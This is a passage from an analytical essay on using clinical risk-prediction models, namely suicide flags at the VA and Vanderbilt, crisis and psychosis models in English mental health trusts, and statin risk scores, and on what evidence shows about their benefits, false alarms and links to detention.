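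Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimate to 5 points, which the VA and others usually quote as a 5% reduction. The adjustment more than doubled the result, which is odd when it covers only two characteristics, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Recorded attempts were also changing at slightly different rates in the groups before anyone was flagged. But clinicians who pay closer attention to a veteran may record attempts they would otherwise have missed, which would hide some of the benefit.

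Other outcomes also improved. In adjusted estimates, flagged veterans had about eight fewer psychiatric admissions per 100 people over six months, and slightly fewer days with an emergency visit. They also kept more of their outpatient appointments. Among those with no safety plan in the previous two years, the share who got one rose by about 8 percentage points.

McCarthy and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths from suicide or from all causes. Among flagged veterans, 0.25% died by suicide in the earlier period and 0.28% under the programme. The adjusted estimate of the programme's effect ranges from about six fewer suicides per 10,000 flagged veterans to 19 more. That range is too wide to rule out a worthwhile benefit or a serious harm. Detecting a 10% reduction would have taken at least 430,598 observations, but the researchers had 146,223.

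McCarthy's later slides report that a 2025 follow-up analysis by Dent and colleagues also had negative findings on mortality. Yet David Shulkin, who ran the VA when the programme began, told Government Executive that research had shown it was saving veterans' lives. The published results support a claim about attempts and admissions, but not the claim that the programme saved lives.

The 2021 evaluation covers a period when the programme was still getting started. The table gives the share of flagged veterans for whom staff completed each task.

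| Task | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator acknowledged the flag | 87% | 98% | 100% |
| Clinician acknowledged it | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Clinician reviewed the veteran's care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| Clinician tried to make contact | 43% | 86% | 99% |
| Clinician reached the veteran | 32% | 61% | about 88% |

The last row multiplies the share of veterans whom clinicians tried to contact by the share of those attempts that succeeded. In the first month, clinicians failed to reach two-thirds of flagged veterans. An evaluation that counts every flagged veteran as part of the programme will therefore understate the effect of a successful call. The later figures show that a large health system can get its staff to act on nearly every flag, though they don't measure the quality of the conversations. Staff responded that consistently to few of the ward alerts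 described earlier. Some coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to pursue veterans who did not respond.

### Version 2.0

The VA replaced the algorithm in June 2025. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, the new version uses 650 variables and draws on the records of more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019. Its developers say it finds more of the people at risk and performs equitably across demographic groups.

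Fairness had become a public issue in 2024, when the Fuller Project, a news organisation, reported that the old model gave more weight to being a white man than to risk factors that mainly affect women. Version 2.0 includes military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, so a woman with such a history may now rank high enough to get a call she would not have received before. Because the number of flags at each site is fixed, someone else who would have been flagged no longer is.

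The move from 61 variables to 650 reverses an earlier decision to use fewer. Kessler had found that adding variables improves predictions up to a point and then makes them worse, and the VA's first model, with 381, did no better than his shorter one. With a larger set of records and newer methods, a model may be able to use more variables before its predictions get worse. A better ranking can save more lives only if the calls work.

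### Pop-ups in a neurology clinic

REACH VET identifies patients between appointments, whereas researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee tested flags that appear while the patient is in the clinic. They chose neurology clinics for their study, *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025), because some neurological illnesses, such as Huntington's disease, raise the risk of suicide, and because these clinics did not screen every patient for it.

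When a patient checked in, a model estimated the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the risk was 2% or more, the software randomly chose between an interruptive alert and a line in the patient's summary panel that read "elevated suicide risk score". A clinician who moved the pointer over that line saw the same pop-up as in the alert and could act on it in the same way.

From August 2022 to February 2023, the model flagged 596 of 7,732 encounters, or 8%, involving 561 patients.

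| | Interruptive alert | Passive icon |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to screen | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes contain an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |
| Suicidal events recorded within 30 days | 0 | 0 |

The pop-up changed what clinicians did, but only 63 of the 121 encounters in which they chose to screen had an assessment in the notes. In the other 58, the clinician may have asked without writing it down, or clicked "yes" to clear the screen. The 22% is therefore the safer figure. In the same clinics a year earlier, 8% of encounters with patients at similar predicted risk had a documented assessment. The passive icon did worse than no icon, perhaps because some clinicians relied on it and then overlooked it, though comparing different years can't establish that.

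The ethics board waived patient consent because Walsh and colleagues argued that asking for it would bias the trial. A patient who has just signed a form about suicide prediction may well raise the subject, and her neurologist may then feel obliged to assess her whatever the screen displays. Clinicians would also find the flag harder to ignore when they had good reason to disagree with it. Both groups would have had more conversations about suicide, and the difference between the displays would have shrunk.

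This is a good reason for a waiver in a trial of this kind, since an assessment is a mild intervention and neither group received less than usual care. It would not justify keeping the scoring from patients in routine use. If telling patients about it leads more of them to talk about suicide, clinicians may well be better able to help them, even though the same effect would bias a trial. Vanderbilt could also have told patients after the trial ended without biasing the results.

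### Why no recorded events is not good news

The trial could not have shown whether the alerts prevented suicide attempts, so the zeros in the table do not show that they did. Its main outcome was the clinician's decision to screen, and it was far too small to compare attempts or deaths. Every flagged patient was in a group with some kind of alert, so the trial had no group without alerts. Walsh and colleagues say that a much larger trial comparing the alerts with ordinary care is needed.

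The absence of recorded suicide attempts in either group raises doubt about the model. The average predicted risk was 3.4% in one group and 3.3% in the other. If these predictions were accurate, about 19 of the 561 patients would have attempted suicide within 30 days. Screening cannot explain the absence, because about ten of the 19 should have been in the group with the passive icon, where hardly anyone was screened.

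The researchers looked for attempts only in the medical centre's own records, so they would have missed a patient who went to another hospital or told nobody. They are unlikely to have missed all 19. More probably, the model's estimates were much too high for neurology patients. With no events in 596 encounters, the true rate of recorded attempts is unlikely to be above about 0.5%. A 2% threshold means little if a score of 2% corresponds to a real risk of 0.5% or less. The clinics could recalibrate the scores, but only after recording enough attempts.

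If the true rate is 0.5% and a pop-up would cut it by a fifth, a trial would need roughly 72,000 flagged encounters in each group, by the rule of thumb McCarthy and colleagues used for their own calculation. These clinics had about 600 flagged encounters in six months, so they would need more than a century to fill both groups. Only a very large health system, or several systems together, could run such a trial.

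### A cheap offer of help that may have done harm

In *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022), Gregory Simon and colleagues randomised 18,882 outpatients from four American health systems, enough to study self-harm. They identified patients who reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine depression questionnaire, rather than using an algorithm.

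One group received their usual care and were not contacted by trial staff. Another was offered care management, in which staff contacted patients to assess their risk and helped them to get follow-up care. The third was offered online training in four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to manage intense emotions. The skills were mindfulness, mindfulness of the present emotion, acting against an urge, and slow breathing. A coach sent reminders and encouragement. Both programmes lasted up to a year, supplemented any care patients already had, and ran mostly through online messages.

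*Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, the trial's protocol, describes a modified Zelen design, in which patients were assigned to outreach or usual care as soon as their records showed that they were at risk, before anyone had asked for their consent. The design suits the question because a health service that adopts outreach also has to offer it to people who have not asked for it. The results measure the effect of offering outreach, whether or not patients accept it.

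Over 18 months, 162 of 6,187 patients in usual care harmed themselves, some of them fatally. In the care management group, 172 of 6,230 did, which is not significantly different. In the skills group, 206 of 6,227 did, a risk 29% higher than in usual care, with a margin of error from 2% to 64%. At the usual-care rate, about 163 patients in the skills group would have harmed themselves, so the offer of skills training was associated with roughly 43 more people harming themselves, or one in every 145 who received the offer.

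The result could be partly chance. The lower end of the confidence interval is close to no effect, and the increase was not significant when Simon and colleagues counted only severe self-harm or used a broader definition. No one knows how four skills and some encouraging messages could do harm, and only 39% of patients took an active part. Patients may have felt dismissed, or they may have tried the exercises in a crisis, found that they didn't work and lost hope.

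Even so, the trial undermines the assumption behind many proposals for acting on flags that a light, inexpensive response may not help much but cannot hurt. Under the threshold formula, an action whose benefit, B, is zero or negative is not justified at any level of risk. The 0.8% threshold from the economic analysis described earlier, above which safety planning was worth its cost, also assumes that safety planning prevents attempts.

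Simon and colleagues conclude only that these two programmes had no benefit over usual care in these health systems. They write that their findings "do not argue against systematic efforts to identify and address suicide risk" (quoted in Psychiatric News, 2022). The Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* adds that all the patients had access to specialist mental health care, and that the results might differ for people without it.

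That reading is fair, and a message from a stranger is very different from a call from one's own psychiatrist. The trial is not evidence that REACH VET harms veterans, but it shifts the burden of proof onto anyone who wants to add a response to a flag without testing it. The VA could test its own response by extending the calls to a random half of the veterans who rank just below the top 0.1% and comparing the two halves over several years. Veterans who get a call now would still get one.

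### Should a flag decide who gets help?

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for the health service, tells staff not to use risk assessment tools to decide who should be offered treatment after self-harm. In its 2025 guidance on suicide prevention, NHS England asks staff in mental health services to stop sorting people into levels of risk and to work out with each patient what would keep them safe. A 2025 meta-analysis in *PLOS Medicine* concluded that machine-learning models are not accurate enough to justify changing this advice.

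The advice rests mainly on what happens to people whom a tool misclassifies. A flagged patient may be treated as dangerous, though they will probably not attempt suicide. An unflagged patient may be turned away because of a low score, though most people who die by suicide are in that group. If the VA had offered mental health care only to the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores, it would have refused care to at least 97 of every 100 patients who later died by suicide. Anyone who asks for help after harming themselves has needs that a score does not measure but a clinician can assess directly.

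Defenders of flags can accept all of this and still argue that false alarms matter only in proportion to the harm they do. If the response is cheap and safe, net benefit can be positive even at a very low predictive value. In the study by Shortreed and colleagues, a suicide attempt followed 11% of visits with risk scores in the top 1%. In a net benefit calculation with a threshold of 0.8%, the 89 false alarms in every 100 of these flags offset less than one of the 11 true ones. *Implementing Machine Learning Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Clinical Practice* (Bentley, Zuromski and colleagues, 2022) also cites research that found existing models accurate enough to be cost-effective when paired with treatments that work.

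Supporters of algorithmic flags can also point out that the alternatives miss people. McCarthy reports that in VA data, 72% of suicides were among patients who had answered no to a questionnaire item about suicidal thoughts. Some may have feared being sent to hospital, and others may not have felt suicidal that day. An algorithm that uses the medical record does not depend on what patients are willing to say.

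Much of the disagreement goes away once we separate flags used to add care from flags used to ration it. NICE is concerned with people who have already harmed themselves and are seeing a clinician. They should all have a proper assessment, so a score adds little and may give staff an excuse to do less. In the Vanderbilt neurology clinics, hardly anyone asked about suicide, so a flag could prompt a conversation that would not otherwise have happened. A service can, without contradiction, use a high score to offer more care and refuse to withhold care because of a low one.

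The distinction is hard to maintain when staff are short. A psychiatrist who spends an hour on a flagged patient cannot spend it on the next person on the waiting list, so a flag meant to add care ends up rationing it. At the VA, about 360 veterans receive a flag for each one who dies by suicide within six months. If the calls prevented one such death in 100, the VA would have to act on about 36,000 flags to prevent one death. At an hour each, that is about 20 years of one clinician's working time. Many people would think this time well spent, particularly if the calls also prevent attempts and admissions, but others would want to know what the clinician could have done with it for patients who had asked to see her.

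Low predictive value is not enough to reject suicide flags, but the net benefit argument for them assumes that the response to a flag is cheap, safe and effective. Evidence that any particular response meets all three conditions is still limited.

### What clinicians expect to happen

Whether a response stays cheap and safe also depends on what clinicians do when an alarming message appears. Bentley and colleagues held ten focus groups in early 2020 with 40 staff of Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, mostly psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors. When participants described how they already dealt with patients at risk, at least one person in nine of the groups mentioned sending them to the emergency department or having them admitted. A safety plan or another brief suicide-specific intervention came up in only two groups.

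This is a serious problem for the net benefit argument, which assumes the response to a flag is mild. If a flag leads a worried doctor to send the patient to an emergency department, a false alarm means a night on a trolley and perhaps a detention, so the threshold should be far above 2%.

Fear of blame also gives doctors a reason to admit patients flagged as high-risk. Liability was the most common concern about the models, and the only one that came up in all ten groups. Many participants worried that a court would hold them responsible if they sent a flagged patient home and the patient then died.

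Participants in several groups expected flags to lead to more emergency referrals and longer waits for psychiatric care. They also thought how useful a flag was would depend on what they could offer the patient afterwards. In seven groups, people feared that staff would get used to the alerts and stop responding. Over half of the 40 participants already thought they got too many automated alerts of all kinds.

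Participants in nine of the ten groups expressed interest or said they might come to trust such a model, and they particularly liked the idea of finding high-risk patients they would otherwise miss. Participants in every group wanted to see which facts had raised the score. This would help clinicians spot errors in the record, though the earlier experiment with biased models suggests that explanations may not stop them from following a bad score.

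Staff who treat children and young adults have similar worries, and a few of their own. Dayal, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Perspectives of Pediatric Health Care Providers, Youth Patients, and Caregivers*, surveyed 45 staff at Johns Hopkins and an affiliated institute in Baltimore and interviewed eight. Almost half of those surveyed had ethical concerns. Those interviewed said that good, accessible care must be in place before anyone switches the flags on. One feared that "we'll be responsible for people that aren't right in front of us", such as a teenager who gets a flag and then misses the appointment. Others expected that some patients would not want their parents to know.

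REACH VET deals with part of this by assigning each flag to a named clinician and recording every attempt to make contact, so a clinician who cannot reach a veteran can prove that she tried. The programme also makes its tasks explicit, which may reduce what staff in Baltimore called "decision paralysis", when a clinician sees a risk but does not know what to do next. A hospital that copies the list without the coordinators would make its clinicians responsible for flagged patients while giving them little of this help.

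Dayal and colleagues also interviewed nine young patients and one caregiver. They liked the idea that software might notice someone too afraid to ask for help, but wanted to give explicit consent before it used their records. One said that a doctor who spent a visit for a twisted ankle asking about depression would seem not to be listening. Several doubted that a model could detect an immediate crisis, because the trigger is often not in the record. Most of the clinicians surveyed, however, wanted the flag to warn of immediate crises.

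Ten interviews are too few to generalise from, and the researchers did not invite teenagers who had reported suicidal thoughts during their earlier study. The teenagers most likely to be flagged may feel differently about it, and a service planning to use flags would need to ask them.

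## Predicting crisis and psychosis in mental health services

Psychiatric emergencies are much more common than suicide attempts, so a model that predicts them can be right more often. Three English mental health trusts, the NHS organisations that run psychiatric care for an area, have shown staff a model's predictions of crisis or psychosis. In all three, clinicians decide how to respond to a high score, but their services can also detain people.

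### South London: finding psychosis early

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, in which people may hear voices or hold false beliefs that nobody can talk them out of. Specialist clinics assess people who seem likely to develop it, but services identify only 5% to 12% of patients before their first episode. In *Real-world implementation of precision psychiatry*, Oliver, Spada and colleagues (2021) tried to identify more of these patients early with a calculator built into the records of the South London and Maudsley trust. The calculator estimates risk from a patient's age, gender, ethnicity and first diagnosis.

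From May 2018 to April 2019, software ran the calculator every week on new patients over 14. If a patient's risk of psychosis within two years was at least 5%, researchers emailed the patient's clinician, and later phoned if the clinician did not reply. The clinician could tell the patient about a face-to-face assessment and refer them if they agreed. The researchers chose 5% after asking local clinicians what might be useful, but they call the threshold arbitrary and do not recommend it for ordinary care. A 5% threshold seems reasonable for offering a conversation, but would not be for prescribing a powerful drug.

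| Stage | Patients |
|---|---|
| Software screened the record | 3,722 |
| Risk was 5% or more | 117 |
| Researchers alerted a clinician | 115 |
| Clinician replied | 89 |
| Patient was still eligible | 71 |
| Clinician referred the patient for assessment | 39 |

In Lambeth, where the researchers had told staff about the project beforehand, clinicians answered 85% of alerts, compared with 74% in the other three boroughs. Lambeth had only 34 alerts, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Naming the patient in the email had a clearer effect. Clinicians answered 59% of emails that named the patient and 38% of those that gave only an identity number.

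About a third of the alerts led to a referral. Oliver and colleagues counted referrals, not completed assessments, so the alerts led to assessments for at most 39 people. The most common reason for not referring a patient was that they were already acutely ill and needed intensive care in hospital or at home, so the offer of an assessment came too late.

Of the 101 flagged patients whom the researchers could follow, nine developed a psychotic disorder within six months, or 12% after adjusting for shorter follow-up in some patients. Among everyone screened, 38 patients developed one, so about three-quarters of the new cases were in patients who had not been flagged. The risk was as high in flagged patients who were not referred as in those who were, which Oliver and colleagues link to earlier findings that clinicians are too optimistic. But the main reason for not referring patients was unrelated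 to optimism, and only three of the unreferred patients developed psychosis.

It is also unclear how much the calculator added to what clinicians already knew. Of the 88 flagged patients whose details the paper gives, clinicians had diagnosed 84 with either bipolar disorder or a brief psychotic episode. The alerts may still have usefully reminded clinicians that a specialist assessment was available, but a rule based on diagnosis alone might have produced much the same alerts.

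The calculator's estimated rate of psychosis is about 2.7 times as high for a Black patient as for a white patient of the same age, gender and diagnosis. White patients made up 60% of those screened and 40% of those flagged. Including ethnicity may make the estimates more accurate, but it also means that the consequences of being flagged, good or bad, fall disproportionately on Black patients.

### Birmingham: a fortnightly list of 25 names

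The Birmingham and Solihull trust tried to predict crises of any kind. Garriga, Mas and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning model to predict mental health crises from electronic health records*, defined a crisis as an urgent need for services such as emergency assessment, home treatment or a hospital bed, after at least a week without such a need. They built their model from the records of 17,122 patients who had been in crisis before. Each week the model estimates the risk of a new crisis within 28 days.

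The model's sensitivity is 58% at a specificity of 85%. At the base rate of 4%, 400 of 10,000 patients would have a crisis. The model would flag 232 of them, along with 1,440 others, so about one in seven flagged patients would have a crisis. The area under the curve is 0.80, but a simpler model using only the diagnosis and the time since the last crisis reached 0.75. Much of the model's accuracy therefore comes from facts that a patient's team already knows.

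Every two weeks from November 2018 to May 2019, four community teams, mostly nurses, received a list of the 25 patients with the highest scores. They could phone, visit or do nothing. For each patient, they filled in one form after reading the prediction and another a week later.

On the first form, the teams said they were already managing the risk in 65% of cases and had seen the patient within the past week in another 15%. They planned a new call or visit in 12%. They formally disagreed with only 7% of the predictions, yet rated 38% of the listed patients as low-risk, so they may sometimes have agreed out of politeness or haste.

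On the second form, clinicians rated 64% of the predictions as useful. They said the predictions had helped them try to prevent a crisis in 19% of cases, notice that a patient was getting worse in 17%, and set priorities in 28%. One team found 71% of its predictions unhelpful, compared with no more than 30% in any other team. Garriga and colleagues could not explain the difference.

These are opinions about usefulness, and nobody knows how many crises the list prevented. The Health Foundation's *Using predictive analysis to prevent mental health crisis* goes beyond the evidence when it reports that clinicians were able to use the tool to prevent a flagged crisis. The test had no comparison group. Garriga and colleagues say they could not observe what would have happened without a response, because ignoring the predictions would have been unethical and unlawful. But a trial would not require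 anyone to ignore a prediction. The trust could have randomly chosen which teams got the list first, while the others continued their usual care.

No trial of that kind seems to have followed. Koa Health, the company behind the model, wrote in *Groundbreaking machine learning algorithm accurately predicts mental health crises* that it would need larger studies for regulatory approval. Its later published work is about accuracy. In one project, researchers adapted the method to a private hospital in Chicago with about 3,000 patients, around 30 of whom were heading for a crisis at any one time. According to *Predicting mental health crises… will it work for MY patients?*, the 100 patients ranked highest each week included seven or eight of the 30, which it says adds up to over 360 crises a year "potentially mitigated or even prevented".

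That total counts every predicted crisis as prevented. It also appears to count some crises more than once, because each weekly list covers the next four weeks and the same crisis can appear on four lists. The number of separate crises on the lists could be nearer 90 a year.

In an American field trial, a mental health team contacted people whom a model had ranked as likely to go to jail. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) reports a difference of 2.9 percentage points in the share who needed an ambulance, which could easily be chance. The trial is weak evidence about Birmingham's model, because the two models predict different events, but it is another case in which reaching the right people did not clearly improve their health.

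### Manchester: a good model that staff seldom rely on

The Management and Supervision Tool (MaST), from the data company Holmusk, also predicts crises within 28 days. *Derivation and Validation of the Management and Supervision Tool (MaST)* (Patel, Oram and colleagues, 2022) defines a crisis as admission to a psychiatric hospital or acceptance by a community crisis service. The predictors include housing, employment and whether the patient is already under the Mental Health Act. MaST displays the results to community staff and their supervisors, alongside how often each patient has had contact with the team, but does not trigger any action automatically.

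Researchers at the University of Manchester, working with Holmusk and the local trust, evaluated MaST in 15 community teams. They interviewed staff 85 times, observed 90 meetings and analysed the records of 35,943 people. Their summary in the Health Research Authority's *The value of AI in mental health services* reports an area under the curve of 0.85. The 20% of patients with the highest scores had 75% of the crises. The researchers say this beats earlier models, but the comparison somewhat favours MaST, because it covers anyone referred to a community team, while Birmingham's model ranked only people who had already been in crisis. It is easier to tell settled patients from unsettled ones than to rank the unsettled patients.

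Staff valued the screen for tracking contacts and for supervision, but they relied more on experience and continuing contact with patients than on the score when judging who was close to a crisis.

Clinicians may have been right to rely on their own judgement. A nurse who has visited a man every fortnight for three years knows what he is like when he stops sleeping, while his record may show only that he attended. The model's high-risk group is also large, so a nurse with 30 patients would have about six in it and could probably have named most of them. In Birmingham, the teams had already acted on the risk in four-fifths of the predicted cases before they saw the predictions.

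On the other hand, staff would probably trust their experience whether or not it made them accurate. The counsellors in Meehl's studies knew their students well and still predicted no better than an equation. Taquet, Fazel and Rush (2025) developed the score in *Transdiagnostic early warning score for psychiatric hospitalisation* because they regard clinical judgement alone as prone to bias. Some of the neglect in Manchester happened because staff had gaps in their training, awkward data systems and more patients than they could handle, not because they had weighed the score and rejected it.

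The evaluation cannot settle this, because the summary reports how well the model predicted crises but not how well staff did. To measure this, each worker could list the fifth of their patients they think most likely to have a crisis, without looking at MaST. If many crises occurred among patients picked only by the model, staff are not using useful information, but if they occurred mainly among patients picked only by staff, the model adds little.

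If nobody has seen a high-scoring patient for a month, supervisors could ask why. The score would then serve as a second opinion, as *Prognostic predictions in psychosis* (2025) recommends for such models, and someone who knows the patient would still make the decision.

### What people with psychosis fear from an alert

Eisner, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*, interviewed 58 people in six parts of the United Kingdom in 2022 and 2023. The researchers described a system that would predict relapse from questionnaires on a phone and from data on movement and sleep. The system is more intrusive than the three hospital models, and none of the interviewees had used it. In July 2026, the wider study was still listed as recruiting in its register entry, ISRCTN's *CONNECT* (2023).

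Many participants expected mistakes at first and accepted them, provided the system improved and staff were honest about its accuracy. They would lose trust after repeated false alarms, and a few people would accept no errors at all. Some feared that a false warning might make them ill by making them worry about relapsing. Others thought a missed relapse was worse, since they might take the lack of a warning as proof that they were well.

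Most participants wanted a person to check each alert, ideally by ringing to ask how they were. One participant, who sometimes sleeps until one in the afternoon for enjoyment, pointed out that people who know this would not mistake it for a relapse. But clinicians who know the patient may not know how to read the data, so several participants preferred a specialist team. A service would probably need a specialist to discard obvious errors and a clinician who knows the patient to make the call.

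How people felt about false alarms depended heavily on how they expected their team to react. Those who trusted their clinicians imagined a short conversation, while those with experience of coercion expected to be "sectioned" (detained under the Mental Health Act) or put on a higher dose. One participant's worried mother had once phoned the care team, and three staff arrived ready to detain the participant. The mother had misunderstood the situation, and had to write to the hospital before it would let the participant go. No algorithm was involved, but the case shows how much harm a false alarm can do when the response is severe.

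Others feared they would feel rejected if overstretched staff did nothing. Nearly everyone said that using the system should be a choice and never a condition of getting care. Some worried that clinicians would label people who declined as uncooperative. Some were enthusiastic, especially people who live alone or don't notice when they are getting worse. One person hoped that direct data would stop doctors from believing second-hand reports over the patient's own account.

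All the participants were in contact with services and well enough for an interview. People who avoid services because they fear detention are likely to be even warier.

### Could a score justify detention?

None of the three trusts detains people on the strength of a score. The case for doing so can nevertheless be put quite simply:

1. A service may detain or forcibly treat someone with a mental disorder when this is a proportionate way to prevent serious harm.
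2. Whether it is proportionate depends on how likely the harm is.
3. A well-tested score estimates that likelihood better than a clinician's impression does.
4. A high enough score can therefore justify detention or forced treatment.

The third premise has decent support. The second is true but leaves a lot out, because whether detention is proportionate also depends on whether it would prevent the harm, whether a milder measure would be enough, and how many people the service would detain unnecessarily.

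Roychowdhury and Adshead (2014), in *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention*, imagine 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will be violent, and a tool with 90% sensitivity and specificity. It correctly flags 90 patients and wrongly flags another 90. They compare this to tossing a coin, but the tool does much better than random selection, which would pick a violent patient only one time in ten. Still, if the flagged patients were detained, half of them would lose their liberty even though they would not have been violent.

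Real tools are less accurate. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which scores a person on factors statistically linked to violence, has a reported sensitivity of 73% and specificity of 63%. Among the same 1,000 patients, a service that relied on it would detain 406 people to prevent 73 from being violent, or between five and six detentions for each person prevented from being violent. If only 1% of patients were going to be violent, that ratio would rise to about 51 to one. Even these ratios assume that detention always prevents violence.

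Roychowdhury and Adshead then compare psychiatric patients with people who may have heart disease. An exercise test, which records the heart's activity during exertion, also has many false positives: in one study, only 13.5% of people with a positive result went on to have a cardiac event. But doctors explain the test and ask for consent beforehand. If the result is bad, the patient can still refuse surgery and carry on smoking. Nobody can keep him in hospital for his own good unless he lacks the capacity to make the decision himself.

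Risk to others only partly justifies treating violent psychiatric patients differently from heart patients, who endanger only themselves. Public health law restricts people with dangerous infections because they endanger others, but psychiatric services also detain people to protect them from themselves. Risk to others also doesn't explain why psychiatric patients should be singled out, since drink and drugs contribute more to violence than mental illness does, and nobody detains heavy drinkers on the basis of a forecast.

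A better defence of compulsion is that severe psychosis can leave someone unable to weigh a decision, as delirium can in a heart patient. This may justify treating a person against her stated wishes, but the risk score adds very little to that case. Someone has to talk to her to find out whether she can make her own decisions today, because a 14% risk of crisis next month doesn't show that.

The three British models are especially poor grounds for compulsion because they partly predict staff decisions. In the Birmingham data, about two-thirds of recorded crisis events were hospitalisations, so a high score partly reflects how often staff have admitted similar patients in the past. If staff then admitted a patient because of her score, the score would have caused the event it predicted.

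The South London calculator triggers an alert when a person's risk of developing psychosis within two years reaches 5%. At that risk, 19 out of 20 people would not develop psychosis, so reaching the threshold could not justify forcing antipsychotic drugs on them. The calculator also uses ethnicity, so any rule that tied detention to its score would make it easier to detain a Black man than a white man of the same age with the same diagnosis.

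Roychowdhury and Adshead prefer structured professional judgement, in which clinicians rate a set list of risk factors and strengths and then explain how harm might come about in that patient's case. They concede that it is not necessarily more accurate than a formula. Its advantage is that a patient can dispute the explanation, for example by pointing out that he no longer lives with the man he used to fight, whereas he cannot argue with a number calculated from his age and ethnicity. They also cite a proposal to limit preventive detention to the kind of harm a person has already done, which would rule out such detention for a first episode of psychosis.

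As with suicide flags, fear of blame can push staff towards detention. Releasing someone who then kills leads to an inquiry, but the mistake of detaining someone who would have harmed nobody goes unseen, and only the patient suffers from it.

### When the team that offers help can also detain

Suppose a community nurse phones a woman with psychosis after a risk model flags her, and offers an extra visit. The offer is genuine if she can refuse and be treated exactly as she would have been without the call, but it is partly a threat if refusing makes detention more likely, however kind the nurse is. The woman may not know whether refusing carries that risk, and if she has been detained before, she has good reason to assume it does.

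The patient may then agree to a visit she does not want, or hide her symptoms. She could also avoid the team, but a missed appointment affects the Birmingham score for about 16 weeks, presumably by raising it. Unplanned contact with services has a strong effect for about two weeks, so ringing for help may also raise the score. A patient who understood the model might decide it was safest to attend every appointment and say as little as possible, and the team would then know less about her.

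The nurse can't honestly promise the woman that nothing will happen if she refuses, because the nurse has to act if she says on the phone that she is about to kill herself. But the service could promise that neither the flag nor the refusal will count as a reason for detention. Anyone who later considered detaining her would need grounds that were sufficient without the score, such as what she said and did when they met. That promise is easier to keep if the assessor has not seen the score.

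A service could also have someone outside the treating team make the call, such as a peer worker who has had psychosis and has no part in decisions about detention. Some patients would talk more freely to this person, but others would dislike hearing from a stranger. Many of those Eisner and colleagues interviewed wanted the call to come from someone they knew. The service could ask each patient in advance which they would prefer.

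What the caller offers also matters. *Feasibility Testing And Preliminary Trial Of A Crisis Planning And Monitoring Intervention* (2025) notes that compulsory admissions have been rising in England and that patients often find them traumatising. It considers joint crisis planning the most promising way to prevent repeat compulsory admissions, though hard to put into practice. While a patient is fairly well, she and her team agree on what should happen if she gets worse, such as whom to ring and which treatments she would accept. If a flag prompted the nurse to offer to write such a plan, the woman would gain some say over any later compulsion, and the plan would still be useful if the flag was wrong.

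## Risk prediction in primary care

General practices mostly use risk scores for longer-term risks, such as a heart attack in the next ten years. Clinicians and patients usually have time to discuss the score, and a patient who disagrees with the advice can choose not to take the tablets. Practices also score all their patients to decide whom to contact, but the evidence that this helps is much weaker.

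### Who should be offered a statin

Statins lower cholesterol, which reduces the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In England, NICE's *Cardiovascular disease* (2023) recommends that GPs estimate that risk with QRISK3, a calculator for people aged 25 to 84 without cardiovascular disease. If the ten-year risk is 10% or more, and changes in diet and exercise have not worked or are unsuitable, the GP should offer a statin.

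Until 2014 the threshold was 20%. Halving it to 10% made about 4.5 million more people eligible, including many whose only risk factor was their age. Nearly all men over 60 and all women over 75 were above the new threshold.

Prescribing changed much less than the guideline did. Among people starting a statin whose records included a risk score, the average risk fell from 21.85% to 18.65%, according to the NHS's *Impact of lowering the risk threshold for statin treatment on statin prescribing*.

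When NICE reviewed the 10% threshold in 2023, the evidence showed that statins were also cost-effective below it. The committee kept the threshold because only about half of the people above it were taking a cholesterol-lowering drug. It thought treating more of them would do more good than making more people eligible. NICE does not know whether the other half were never offered a drug, refused it or stopped taking it. More effort by GPs would help those who were never offered one, but those who refused after a proper discussion may have made the right choice for themselves.

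NICE added that GPs should not rule out a statin for patients whose risk is below 10% if they make an informed choice to take one, or if the score may underestimate their risk. pharmaphorum's *NICE says statins should be used more widely in NHS* gives NICE's estimates of the benefit. For every 1,000 people who take a statin for ten years, about 20 avoid heart disease or a stroke if their risk is 5%, 40 if it is between 10% and 20%, and 70 if it is above 20%. At a risk of 5%, the other 980 take a daily tablet without this benefit, because 950 would not have developed heart disease or had a stroke without it, and 30 do so despite taking it.

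About 16% of people on high-intensity statins report muscle pain, but NICE attributes only one in 12 of these cases to the drug, or about 13 per 1,000 people taking it. Even if muscle pain were as bad as a stroke, the threshold formula would set the threshold at about 3% (0.013 divided by a 40% reduction in risk). A 10% threshold must therefore reflect something else, such as other side effects, the cost of blood tests, or how much people dislike taking a daily tablet. That dislike varies widely, which is a good reason to let people below the threshold choose a statin.

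### What the score starts

A practice that follows NICE first searches its records for people whose risk is probably above 10%. It then invites them for a full assessment, which they may decline. If they accept, the GP should tell them their risk, explain the benefits and harms of treatment over ten years, and ask what they already believe about their health. The score does not automatically lead to a prescription. If a patient turns down a statin, the practice records that choice and tells them it would be sensible to check their risk again later.

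The conversation also gives the GP a chance to correct the score. NICE lists groups whose risk the calculators may underestimate, including people with HIV, people who have recently stopped smoking and people with autoimmune disease. QRISK3 counts severe mental illness, but the data behind it grouped schizophrenia with moderate depression, and NICE's committee thought moderate depression raises the risk less. A person with schizophrenia may therefore have a higher risk than their score suggests. NICE also accepts that no calculator is very good at predicting who will have a heart attack or stroke, and recommends using calculators as a guide to decisions.

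Targets can undermine the patient's choice. NICE's quality standard *Cardiovascular risk assessment and lipid modification* (2025) describes adults at 10% risk or more as being "prescribed" a statin or another cholesterol-lowering drug, whereas the guideline has GPs "offer" one. If managers counted only prescriptions, a GP whose patients often said no after a careful discussion would look worse than one who never mentioned the alternatives.

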